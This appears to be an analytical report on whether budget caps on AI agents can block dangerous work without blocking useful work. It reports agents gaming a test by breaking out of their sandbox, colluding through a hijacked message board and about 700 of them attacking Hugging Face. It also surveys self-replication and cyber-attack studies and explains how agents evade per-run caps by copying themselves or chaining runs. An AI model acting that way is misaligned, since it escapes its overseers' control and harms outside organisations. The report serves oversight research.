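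Human checks matter for a cap because a person can decide whether the next run is worth paying for. In Anthropic's data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones, and the company considers both figures upper bounds. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. If each intervention ends one run and starts another, a session of the same length had about four runs in December instead of six, each about 50% longer. A cap set to fit runs in August would have interrupted more of them in December, even if the tasks had stayed the same.

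Checking agents' work can take longer than the work itself. When Anthropic rewrote its API, Claude produced a first version of the core in about a week, but validating it took months. According to menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API*, about 98% of the tests were passing in April, but the old and new versions matched on only about a quarter of the real inputs the team compared. The team also found more than a hundred tests that had become less strict during the rewrite. A cap on the first week's work would have affected only a small part of the project's duration.

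### Where the economic value lies

If most of the value of agents comes from short tasks, a low cap would sacrifice little of that value. By number, most tasks are clearly short. Anthropic also found that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. At the time of Anthropic's study, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans nearly five hours, while 99.9% of Claude Code's stretches of work ended within about 42 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first measures human working time. But users may have been getting most of what they wanted from short stretches, with the chance to correct the agent in between.

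The number of tasks is a poor guide to their value, though. At $120 an hour, the human labour Sumner estimated for Bun would have cost $720,000, so the agents saved about $555,000. An agent that does an hour of human work for $2 saves $118. About 4,700 such tasks would save as much as the Bun project.

That comparison probably overstates the value of the large project. Sumner wrote that the team would never have done the rewrite by hand and would realistically have kept fixing bugs in the old code. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise described a rewrite of that size as unaffordable before agents. If nobody would have paid $720,000 for the new version of Bun, it was worth less than that to the company. Its value lies in fixing 128 bugs and running 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests, although it also introduced 19 known faults, which the team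 has since fixed.

Spending offers some evidence that demand is moving towards longer work. GitHub said it tightened its Copilot plans because long sessions with several agents working in parallel now regularly used far more resources than the plans were designed for. Quoting this, the programmer Simon Willison added that heavy users had used about a tenth as many tokens six months earlier. Companies are also giving agents larger jobs. *Anthropic’s Scion* describes how seven people with coding agents built a new system for storing the company's code and moved the company to it in five months. A similar project at Google, with a larger team and somewhat harder problems, took over four years.

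But some spending is waste. Observer's *GitHub COO Kyle Daigle Says the Real A.I. Coding Battle Is About* (2026) repeats reports that Uber used up its AI budget in four months. It also mentions an anonymous consultant's claim that a company spent half a billion dollars after it failed to limit employees' use of Claude Code. Neither case shows that the extra tokens produced work worth the money, and a cap might have saved these companies more than it cost them.

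Most of the large-project examples come from companies that sell AI. GitHub was rewriting its own agent software, Cursor was testing its own product, and Anthropic owns Bun and ran the enzyme search. These companies can use models without paying the public price, and impressive projects attract customers for them. An ordinary business might not find the same work worthwhile. Heumann was an outsider but relied on subscriptions that cost less than 1% of the per-token price.

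Most of these projects also had an unusually good way to check the result, because the agents were rebuilding software that already existed. Bun had a test suite with more than a million checks, Heumann had the original game, and Anthropic could replay a model's answers through its new service to compare the processing. Long runs are much riskier when nobody can easily tell whether the agent has gone wrong, as Heumann's first month shows. Anthropic warns that checking an agent's output in law, medicine and finance may take significant effort. Long tasks may therefore become valuable more slowly in those fields than in software, and a cap that was starting to block valuable work for programmers could still block little for everyone else.

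## Self-replication and acquiring resources

An agent replicates autonomously when it copies itself to other computers and runs there without human help. Tests in 2026 show that an agent can make one copy in under an hour if a weakly protected machine with suitable hardware is available. There is little evidence that an agent can support itself for months. A copy on someone else's machine doesn't use the original agent's budget, so a budget cap has to stop the agent before the first copy is running.

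### The stages of replication

AISI breaks replication into four stages. The agent must obtain money or computing power for its copies. It must obtain the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. It must install the weights and a scaffold on a new machine and start them. Then it must keep its access to the machine and stay out of human control.

AISI's 2025 benchmark *RepliBench* covers these stages with 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks range from setting up a bitcoin wallet and sending a payment to building a control system for a network of machines. In one family, the agent has to install a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same. AISI simulated outside services such as cloud providers where it could, and tested the components separately.

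The best of the seven models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it scored above 50% in nine families. Allowing ten attempts is realistic for an attacker who can retry freely, but it overstates how well an agent would do if it would be caught after its first failure.

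Models have improved a lot since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the new machines. AISI found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

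An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time, if the chances are independent. The stages' budgets add up, so four one-hour stages make a four-hour task, before any retries. A low success rate for the whole chain therefore doesn't mean that a successful run needs a large budget.

An attacker can also skip some stages of replication. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whoever launches the agent can pay for the first machine, and the attacker pays no rent on a stolen machine. The cheapest form of replication may require little more than breaking into a computer and installing software on it.

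### Palisade's experiment

Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested those two steps as one task in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026). The researchers placed an agent on one machine and told it to take over a second one and set up a working copy of a model there. The second machine ran a web application in which they had planted a security flaw. They told the agent which machine to attack but not what the flaw was. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

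Earlier work did not require agents to break into the target. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave their agents access from the start, and one open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts.

The open-weight models in Palisade's test, all from the Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and can't reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

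| Model | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |

For some models, the success rate depends heavily on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its success rate falls to 15% if those runs count as failures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in only 4 of its 40 runs. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and that rewording the task could get past their refusals.

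The older Claude and GPT models broke into targets more often than they produced working copies. Claude Opus 4 took over the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 therefore came from moving a very large set of files and setting up a server to run the model. Customers also want agents to do ordinary engineering work like this, and getting better at it is likely to make replication easier too.

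### What one copy costs

Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. The agent probably spent much of that time waiting, because the larger Qwen model's weights are about 119 gigabytes, and sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 16 minutes. An agent uses hardly any tokens while a file transfers.

Air and colleagues estimate that renting the two GPUs for the larger model costs $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller models need one GPU, which costs $1 to $2. Running the attacking agent for one replication would cost $2.50 to $8 with the larger model and $0.50 to $2 with a smaller one. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each working copy would cost about $13 to $42 with the larger model and $1.50 to $6 with Qwen3.6-27B, the most successful of the smaller models.

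Making a copy therefore costs about as much as an average Copilot session ($2.50 to $15), at least on an easy target. The comparison is loose because the copying figure is for renting hardware and the Copilot figure is for tokens.

Palisade published its agents' transcripts, but the paper has no token counts. If an agent takes one turn a minute for an hour and each turn adds 2,000 new tokens, as in the earlier example, it would use roughly 3.7 million tokens, half as many as the average Copilot session. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower. But a copy would have to use 73 million tokens, about 20 times this estimate, for the budget ratio to reach 10 against the average session.

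A cap on running time looks more promising at first. A half-hour limit would have interrupted very few of the stretches of work that Anthropic timed in Claude Code, and would have stopped most of Palisade's agents before they had produced a working copy.

However, replication is easy to divide into shorter runs. Palisade did this with the open-weight models by having one agent break in and then start a second agent in the background to do the copying, so that the second had a fresh context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Stolen passwords keep working and copied files stay on the target after an agent stops, so the next agent can continue from there, much as the agents in the Bun rewrite continued from saved code. A time limit on each run would do little to prevent replication unless it also covered the agents that the run starts.

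According to Air and colleagues, agents that reached the copying stage typically failed because they ran out of context or a transfer timed out, not because the work was too hard for them. A tight cap might therefore lower the success rate, although better scaffolding could recover much of the loss.

### From one copy to a chain

In a separate test, Palisade rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first one with a single prompt. The agent broke into the second machine, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. All three copies were running after 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. Renting all four machines for that long would cost roughly $15 to $27 at Palisade's prices.

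The chain shows that this is possible but not that it is typical. If each step had the 33% success rate from the main test, an agent would complete three steps in a row about once in 27 tries. In the main test setup, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, where the flaws were different.

Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates from its measurements. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 simulated hours, which means the number doubled about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of easy targets, and the researchers call the result an upper limit. Even with unlimited targets, real replication would probably be slower, because Opus was installing copies of Qwen, which succeeded far less often than Opus did.

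The targets were also much easier than most real systems. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the application stored a password for the whole machine where an intruder could find it. Each machine had suitable GPUs and enough disk space, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues didn't test whether agents could find such servers, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the lab. The experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less worried about AI escaping by itself than about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques. A criminal could find suitable servers in advance and give the agent a list of targets.

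### Why a copy escapes the cap

Suppose an operator caps an agent at 10 million tokens, and the agent needs 4 million to make a working copy. The cap still stops the original, but the copy runs on another machine's GPUs, where the operator can't count its tokens, and it can make further copies. To prevent this, the operator would have needed a cap below 4 million tokens, even though the copies might later use billions.

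Whether a copy escapes a limit on the original agent's account depends on where the copy's model runs. If the copy is only a scaffold that sends requests to the original provider through that account, the limit still applies. A copy that runs on its own weights avoids the limit, but it can use only weights the agent can obtain. Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore escape this way only by handing over to a weaker model.

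*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, built around an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. The team, led from the University of Toronto, released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it spread to 20.4 of them, and some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their requests to copies on machines that had one.

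The worm runs on stolen computing power, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Guan and colleagues point out that it also isn't subject to a provider's usage limits. Renting one A100, a GPU that can run the worm's model, would cost about $170 to $340 a week at Palisade's prices, but the owners of the infected machines would pay that.

Guan and colleagues gave the worm considerable help. Every machine had at least one known type of weakness, and none had active defences. The worm also had purpose-built tools for copying itself, which worked on 88% of the machines it had taken over. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs during the main trials. In a separate test, copies of the worm tried to set up their own model on a captured GPU and succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts.

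Guan and colleagues limited the worm's budget to a set number of steps for each phase of an attack. When it used up the steps for breaking into a machine, it looked for another target. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other copies of the worm could try again later. In this case, limiting each attempt made the whole operation more efficient.

### Earning enough to survive

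An agent that doesn't steal computing power has to pay for it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition for an agent to support itself:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The costs over the same period are for running the model (C_inf), outside tools (C_tool), servers and storage (C_cloud), payment fees (C_tx) and failed attempts (C_retry). An agent that meets this condition can still lose everything if someone shuts down its only machine. Qu and colleagues add that, to persist, the agent also has to start new copies faster than others shut copies down.

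The cost depends mostly on the model's size. The table uses Palisade's rental prices and adds a hypothetical frontier model with 5 terabytes of weights, which would need about 64 H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

| Model | Hardware | Rent per week |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 A100 | $170 to $340 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 H100s | $840 to $1,340 |
| Hypothetical 5-terabyte model | 64 H100s | $27,000 to $43,000 |

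An agent seems able to earn the first of these amounts. Qu and colleagues mention one that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by writing and publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That would cover an A100 at the lower price but not the higher one. But one week's earnings are weak evidence of a steady income, and a model that runs on a single GPU might not earn as much.

Freelance work has been harder for agents. Qu and colleagues report that a leading agent had a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of real freelance projects, though that result predates most of the models in Palisade's test. They conclude that evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods is still limited, and note a lack of thorough benchmarks that compare an agent's earnings with its running costs.

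Simulated businesses provide more recent evidence. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs benchmark in which an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with unreliable suppliers and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a newer version in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Competition reduces everyone's profits, so the gap between these figures overstates how far the models are behind.

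Andon Labs is also running a real shop in San Francisco with an agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna hired the staff and chooses the stock and prices. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about as much for Luna's use of Claude, so that bill alone would have used up the revenue and left nothing for goods, wages or rent.

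Luna's losses were partly due to poor judgement. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and Andon Labs had to step in several times when it overlooked employment law. Andon Labs' founder, Lukas Petersson, said that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests. Software that only needs to cover its own costs also has little reason to run a shop with rent and employees, so Luna's losses don't rule out an easier way to make money online.

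Luna's model use cost about $4,000 a month, while the agent that makes one copy in Palisade's test costs at most $8 to run. A cap of a few hundred dollars might well stop an agent that had to build an honest business to pay for its first copy, but it would not stop one that breaks into a machine or receives money from the person who launched it. The budget ratio is based on the cheapest dangerous route, so the high cost of earning money does little to raise it.

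Identity checks may be a bigger obstacle for an agent than cost. In RepliBench, models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they never passed a simple bank-style identity check, which required a fake ID card and a matching selfie. Many of the models drew crude cards, and more tokens would not have helped much with that. AISI expected models to improve at this soon, because image generators had got better since the test.

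### How high the bar is

In 2024, AI safety researchers debated online how much skill an agent would need to replicate and keep itself running. One argued that fairly little skill was needed, since most people could do tasks like buying computing power, and that more plausible dangers involved expert or superhuman hacking. Another thought the agent would need to be as skilled as a decent but not amazing software engineer, and the first largely conceded this.

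They also disagreed about whether anyone could cut off the supply of computing power. The first researcher thought crimes would be hard to prevent but stopping agents from paying for GPUs would be relatively easy. Others replied that many companies rent out GPUs with hardly any identity checks, and one of them had just rented three eight-GPU servers without any. A third researcher argued that an agent could survive by recruiting people to buy hardware, setting up fake start-ups and operating as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, which the police would struggle to find in full. The researcher thought this would be challenging in places but would not require superhuman ability.

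The 2026 results best fit the view that making a copy takes a software engineer's level of skill. Claude Opus 4 could take over every target but rarely got a model running on one, so the task requires real engineering skill. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one rented GPU, now succeeds a third of the time. The first researcher was right that this level falls well short of expert hacking, since Palisade's targets were easy to break into.

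The evidence on survival is much thinner. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of replication, *RepliBench* and the study by Pan and colleagues, and finds that neither shows sustained replication past realistic obstacles such as the need to evade detection and acquire resources. *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, similarly criticizes earlier tests for often leaving out persistence and giving too little weight to paying for computing power. Guan and colleagues' worm kept going for a week, but nobody was trying to remove it.

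## Break-ins on simulated company networks

Palisade's agents attacked single machines with one planted flaw each. Taking over a company's network takes longer, because the first machine an intruder reaches rarely holds what they want. Researchers test this with a cyber range, a simulated network with its own computers, accounts and services. The agent gets a foothold on the network and a goal, such as reaching a protected database, and must work without human help. Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time. On a range, the agent needs what it took from one machine to get into the next, so one step it can't solve can end the attack.

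AISI's simulated networks provide some of the best available figures for what a dangerous task costs. In the latest tests, a model took over a well-protected network at a median cost of $168, using about ten times as many tokens as an average Copilot session. Nobody was defending the network, though, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, divided into four sections. The agent starts without passwords, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps. The whole attack would take an expert 20 hours, an average of a little under 40 minutes per step.

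Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, it finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Models got further the more tokens they used, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit.

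AISI found that a complete takeover required at least 30 million tokens, so a lower cap would have prevented every one. It would not have prevented all harm, because an agent stopped halfway may already have stolen passwords that a person or another agent could use.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but proved harder. Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the network used for ordinary office computing.

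AISI then received a newer version of the same model. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts at first and in 3 of 10 in the later results. With samples this small, the improvement on The Last Ones could be chance. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three times or fewer in about a quarter of 10-attempt tests, and six times or more in another quarter. The Cooling Tower result does suggest that the newer version was better.

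Failed attempts raise the average number of tokens used per success. If every attempt used its full 100 million tokens, the first version of Mythos Preview would have needed about 330 million tokens per success and the newer one about 170 million. These are upper limits, because a successful run can end early.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every run they completed. Zero Energy has stronger protection than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't plant a way in, so the agents had to find one that AISI didn't know about.

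Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, which AISI built with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Its accounts and Windows machines are split into separate corporate, management and R&D parts. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and security software runs on the computers.

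The agent started on a machine with access to the network but no account on it. Its goal was to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account in the R&D part of the network. AISI gave it no other instructions.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
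| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in a row don't show that a model never fails. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still succeed in every run in about one of every 20 sets of twelve. Even so, an attacker with that success rate would rarely need more than two or three attempts.

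### What a better model changes

A larger budget helps a model only while it can solve the next step. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step, then stalled despite a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Either way, a moderately larger budget would probably have made little difference.

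GPT-5.6 Sol probably had a similar problem on Zero Energy. It had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so it could sustain a long attack. Zero Energy also required original security research. The Astra models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The failed runs don't rule out that Sol could have succeeded with a much larger budget. But if it had needed only slightly more tokens, it would probably have succeeded at least occasionally.

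Once a model can do the whole task, further improvements mostly reduce the cost. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the median cost of taking over Zero Energy fell by 61% and the median time by 64%. Some of the saving came from lower prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the new model's prices per million tokens as $8 for new input and $40 for output, both 20% lower than before, and $0.40 for cached input, which is 60% lower, so the old prices were $10, $50 and $1.

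At the new prices, 73.1 million tokens can cost $168 only if between 75% and 95% of them are cached input. The same tokens would have cost about $240 at the old prices, so the fall from $429 to $240 came from using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix, and the further fall to $168 came from the price cut. This assumes that AISI calculated costs from list prices and that the run with the median number of tokens had roughly the median cost.

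If the two models used the same mix of token types, GPT-6 Astra's median run took about 130 million tokens. A cap of 100 million tokens would then have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs but let at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's finish. A $200 cap or a 24-hour time limit would have had the same effect.

An operator could respond by lowering the cap if useful work had become cheaper by as much, and the evidence suggests that it roughly did. *Testet e pavarura*, an Albanian news report, gives measurements from two outside testers of AI models. Artificial Analysis found that the cost per task on its general benchmark fell from $6.24 to $4.00 (36%) between the two Astra models, and Vals AI found a fall from $21.28 to $10.68 (50%). OpenAI reported falls of more than two-thirds on tests of professional and scientific work. The 61% fall on Zero Energy is within this range, so there is no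 sign here that hacking became cheaper faster than other work. However, the tests are too different to rule out a moderate change in the budget ratio.

### The cost beside human labour and useful work

At $120 an hour, the rate METR uses for its human engineers, $168 pays for 84 minutes of work. A person would have to take over Zero Energy in less time than that to cost less than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Experts who can break into a hardened network probably charge more than $120 an hour, so they would have even less time.

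The Last Ones allows a more direct comparison because AISI estimated how long a human expert would take. Twenty hours of the expert's time would cost $2,400. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85. If Mythos Preview cost the same per token, the newer version's 6 successes in 10 attempts would cost at most $142 each. Even at five times that price, each success would cost about $710, less than a third of the cost of the expert.

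Beside useful agent work, the break-ins are in the middle of the range.

| Task | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average Copilot session | 7.3 million | $2.50 to $15 |
| Average commit in the Bun rewrite | 12 million | $25 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run | About 22 million (estimate) | $50 |
| The Last Ones, smallest budget that was enough | 30 million | – |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run | 73 million | $168 |
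| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run | About 130 million (estimate) | $429 |
| Average pull request in GitHub's rewrite | – | $940 |
| One MirrorCode program | Up to 1 billion | $350 to $2,100 |

The estimate for the fastest run assumes the same average price per token as the median run. If the estimate is right, GPT-6.2 Astra once took over Zero Energy with fewer tokens than any model had needed for The Last Ones, a much less secure network. The setup error may have helped, but the result shows that the budget needed depends on the model as well as the target.

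These figures are more favourable to a budget cap than the ones for self-replication. The fastest run's budget was about 3 times that of an average Copilot session, and the median run's was about 10 times. A cap of 20 million tokens would be just below the smallest budget known to have been enough on either range, and above the 16 million tokens at which performance on SWE-Bench Pro had almost levelled off. A time limit would leave more room between useful and dangerous tasks. 99.9% of Claude Code's stretches of work lasted no more than 42 minutes, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than seven times that.

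The fastest break-in used about a fiftieth of the tokens used for the largest MirrorCode program, so any token cap that allows useful work of that size would also allow the break-in. Whether a cap can block break-ins without blocking useful work therefore depends almost entirely on how much long work the operator wants to keep.

A cap may also make an attack more expensive without preventing it. Suppose only one run in 12 would finish within a cap of about $50. An attacker would need 12 attempts on average and spend up to $600, compared with $168 for a typical run without a cap. The attacker could probably do better by passing notes, stolen passwords and home-made tools from one run to the next. AISI's results don't show how well that would work on Zero Energy, since they come from complete runs.

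### How the test conditions affect the cost

Most of the conditions on Zero Energy made the attack cheaper than it would be on a comparable real network. Help Net Security and Mathur list the main ones, and the table gives each one's likely effect on the cost.

| Condition | Measured cost compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| The models' safeguards against hacking were off | Too low for a public model, about right for one without safeguards |
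| Nobody watched for alerts or responded to them | Too low |
| A setup error gave the models extra access | Too low |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off | Too low |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Too low for a network with newer updates |
| The goal was a single password hash | Too low for an attack that also steals data or keeps its access |
| The network was small | Too low if the agent would have more to search |
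| There were no cloud services, real users or old systems | Could be too low or too high |
| The models had no internet access | Too high |
| Nobody guided the models, and the scaffold could have been better | Too high |

The setup error may have removed a stage of the attack. AISI meant the agents to start by taking over machines on the edge of the network, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them disguise their connections as coming from inside. They could then immediately reach protected services and the servers that manage accounts, though they still had no passwords. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version. The missing stage would add to the budget, as the stages of replication do. If it took as much work as the rest of the attack, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would rise to about $336, which is still less than the cost of three hours of an engineer's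 time. The models might also sometimes fail this stage, and the attacker would then have to pay for the failed runs too.

The narrow goal leaves out what an intruder does after taking control of an administrator account. The intruder may be able to do a lot of damage quickly, but copying large amounts of data or staying hidden for months takes further effort. Zero Energy therefore measures the effort needed to get control of a network, not to carry out a sustained intrusion. The missing defenders could matter more than the work left out at either end of the attack, because they might detect an intruder and shut it out at any point in those 15 hours. The Last Ones is even easier in this respect, because it has no defensive software and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

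Safeguards are a weaker reason to think the real cost is higher, because they may not last. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to reach a similar level of hacking ability during 2027. They might also be cheaper to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's 73.1 million tokens would cost about $34 at GLM-5.2's estimated price of $46 per 100 million tokens, and less than a dollar at DeepSeek V4-Pro's price. Neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro could complete the task, and a future open-weight model might need more tokens, but attackers who ran it themselves would face no cap.

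Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network, Zero Energy, may also be more secure than many companies' networks. Real networks often contain old systems that nobody has updated, and real users can be tricked. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. But Haigh also warns that the test doesn't prove the models can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation, or avoid detection by a capable security team.

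### Attacks on real software

Irregular avoids some of the problems of a simulated network by testing models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Its FrontierCyber benchmark gives the agent a target with no planted flaw and a goal that Irregular can check, such as running commands on a database server. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 of these challenges, of which Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

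| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, the hardest level, and Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The same model had taken over the hardened Zero Energy network every time, so success on one hardened network doesn't carry over to every hardened product. Irregular's difficulty labels are only predictions, and they match the results poorly, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The elite challenges may be far beyond GPT-6 Astra, or a slightly better model may solve some of them.

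GPT-6 Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less than Sol's when Irregular assumed the same price per token, which suggests that the newer model used fewer tokens. Astra's runs cost less even though its successes included more of the hard challenges, which tend to need larger budgets. In an earlier joint study by AISI and Irregular, Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost an average of less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones. A few harder challenges cost close to $100 per run.

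Irregular also tested the models on longer attacks that require planning and recovering from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, and it succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 scenarios. But the two models scored almost the same, 52% and 51%, on a separate set of short tasks about avoiding detection.

During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. One, in a widely used open-source database system, would let an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it and read its data. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the protection that normally contains such an attack, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.

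Irregular is reporting the zero-days to the software's makers, but a criminal could keep one secret and use it against many victims. Only the first attack would need the tokens spent on finding the flaw and working out how to exploit it. A token cap low enough to stop that search might still allow an agent to use the finished attack on one server after another.

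## Intrusions by AI agents on real systems

The real systems that AI agents have broken into had defenders and users, unlike AISI's simulated networks, but nobody designed these intrusions to find the smallest budget that works. In the largest intrusion, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into another company in July 2026, using computing power that OpenAI had given them for a test. Other intrusions involved far fewer agents, or people who picked the targets and made the main decisions. The main public accounts don't give token totals, so any comparison with useful work relies on running times, transcript lengths and numbers of agents.

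### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were not supposed to access Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and some are probably impossible. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Each agent was meant to work alone, without access to the internet.

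Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages, used the service to reach the internet and turned part of it into a message board. Between late July and mid-August, OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, most of them hoping to learn how the test was scored. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

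The table combines times from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators.

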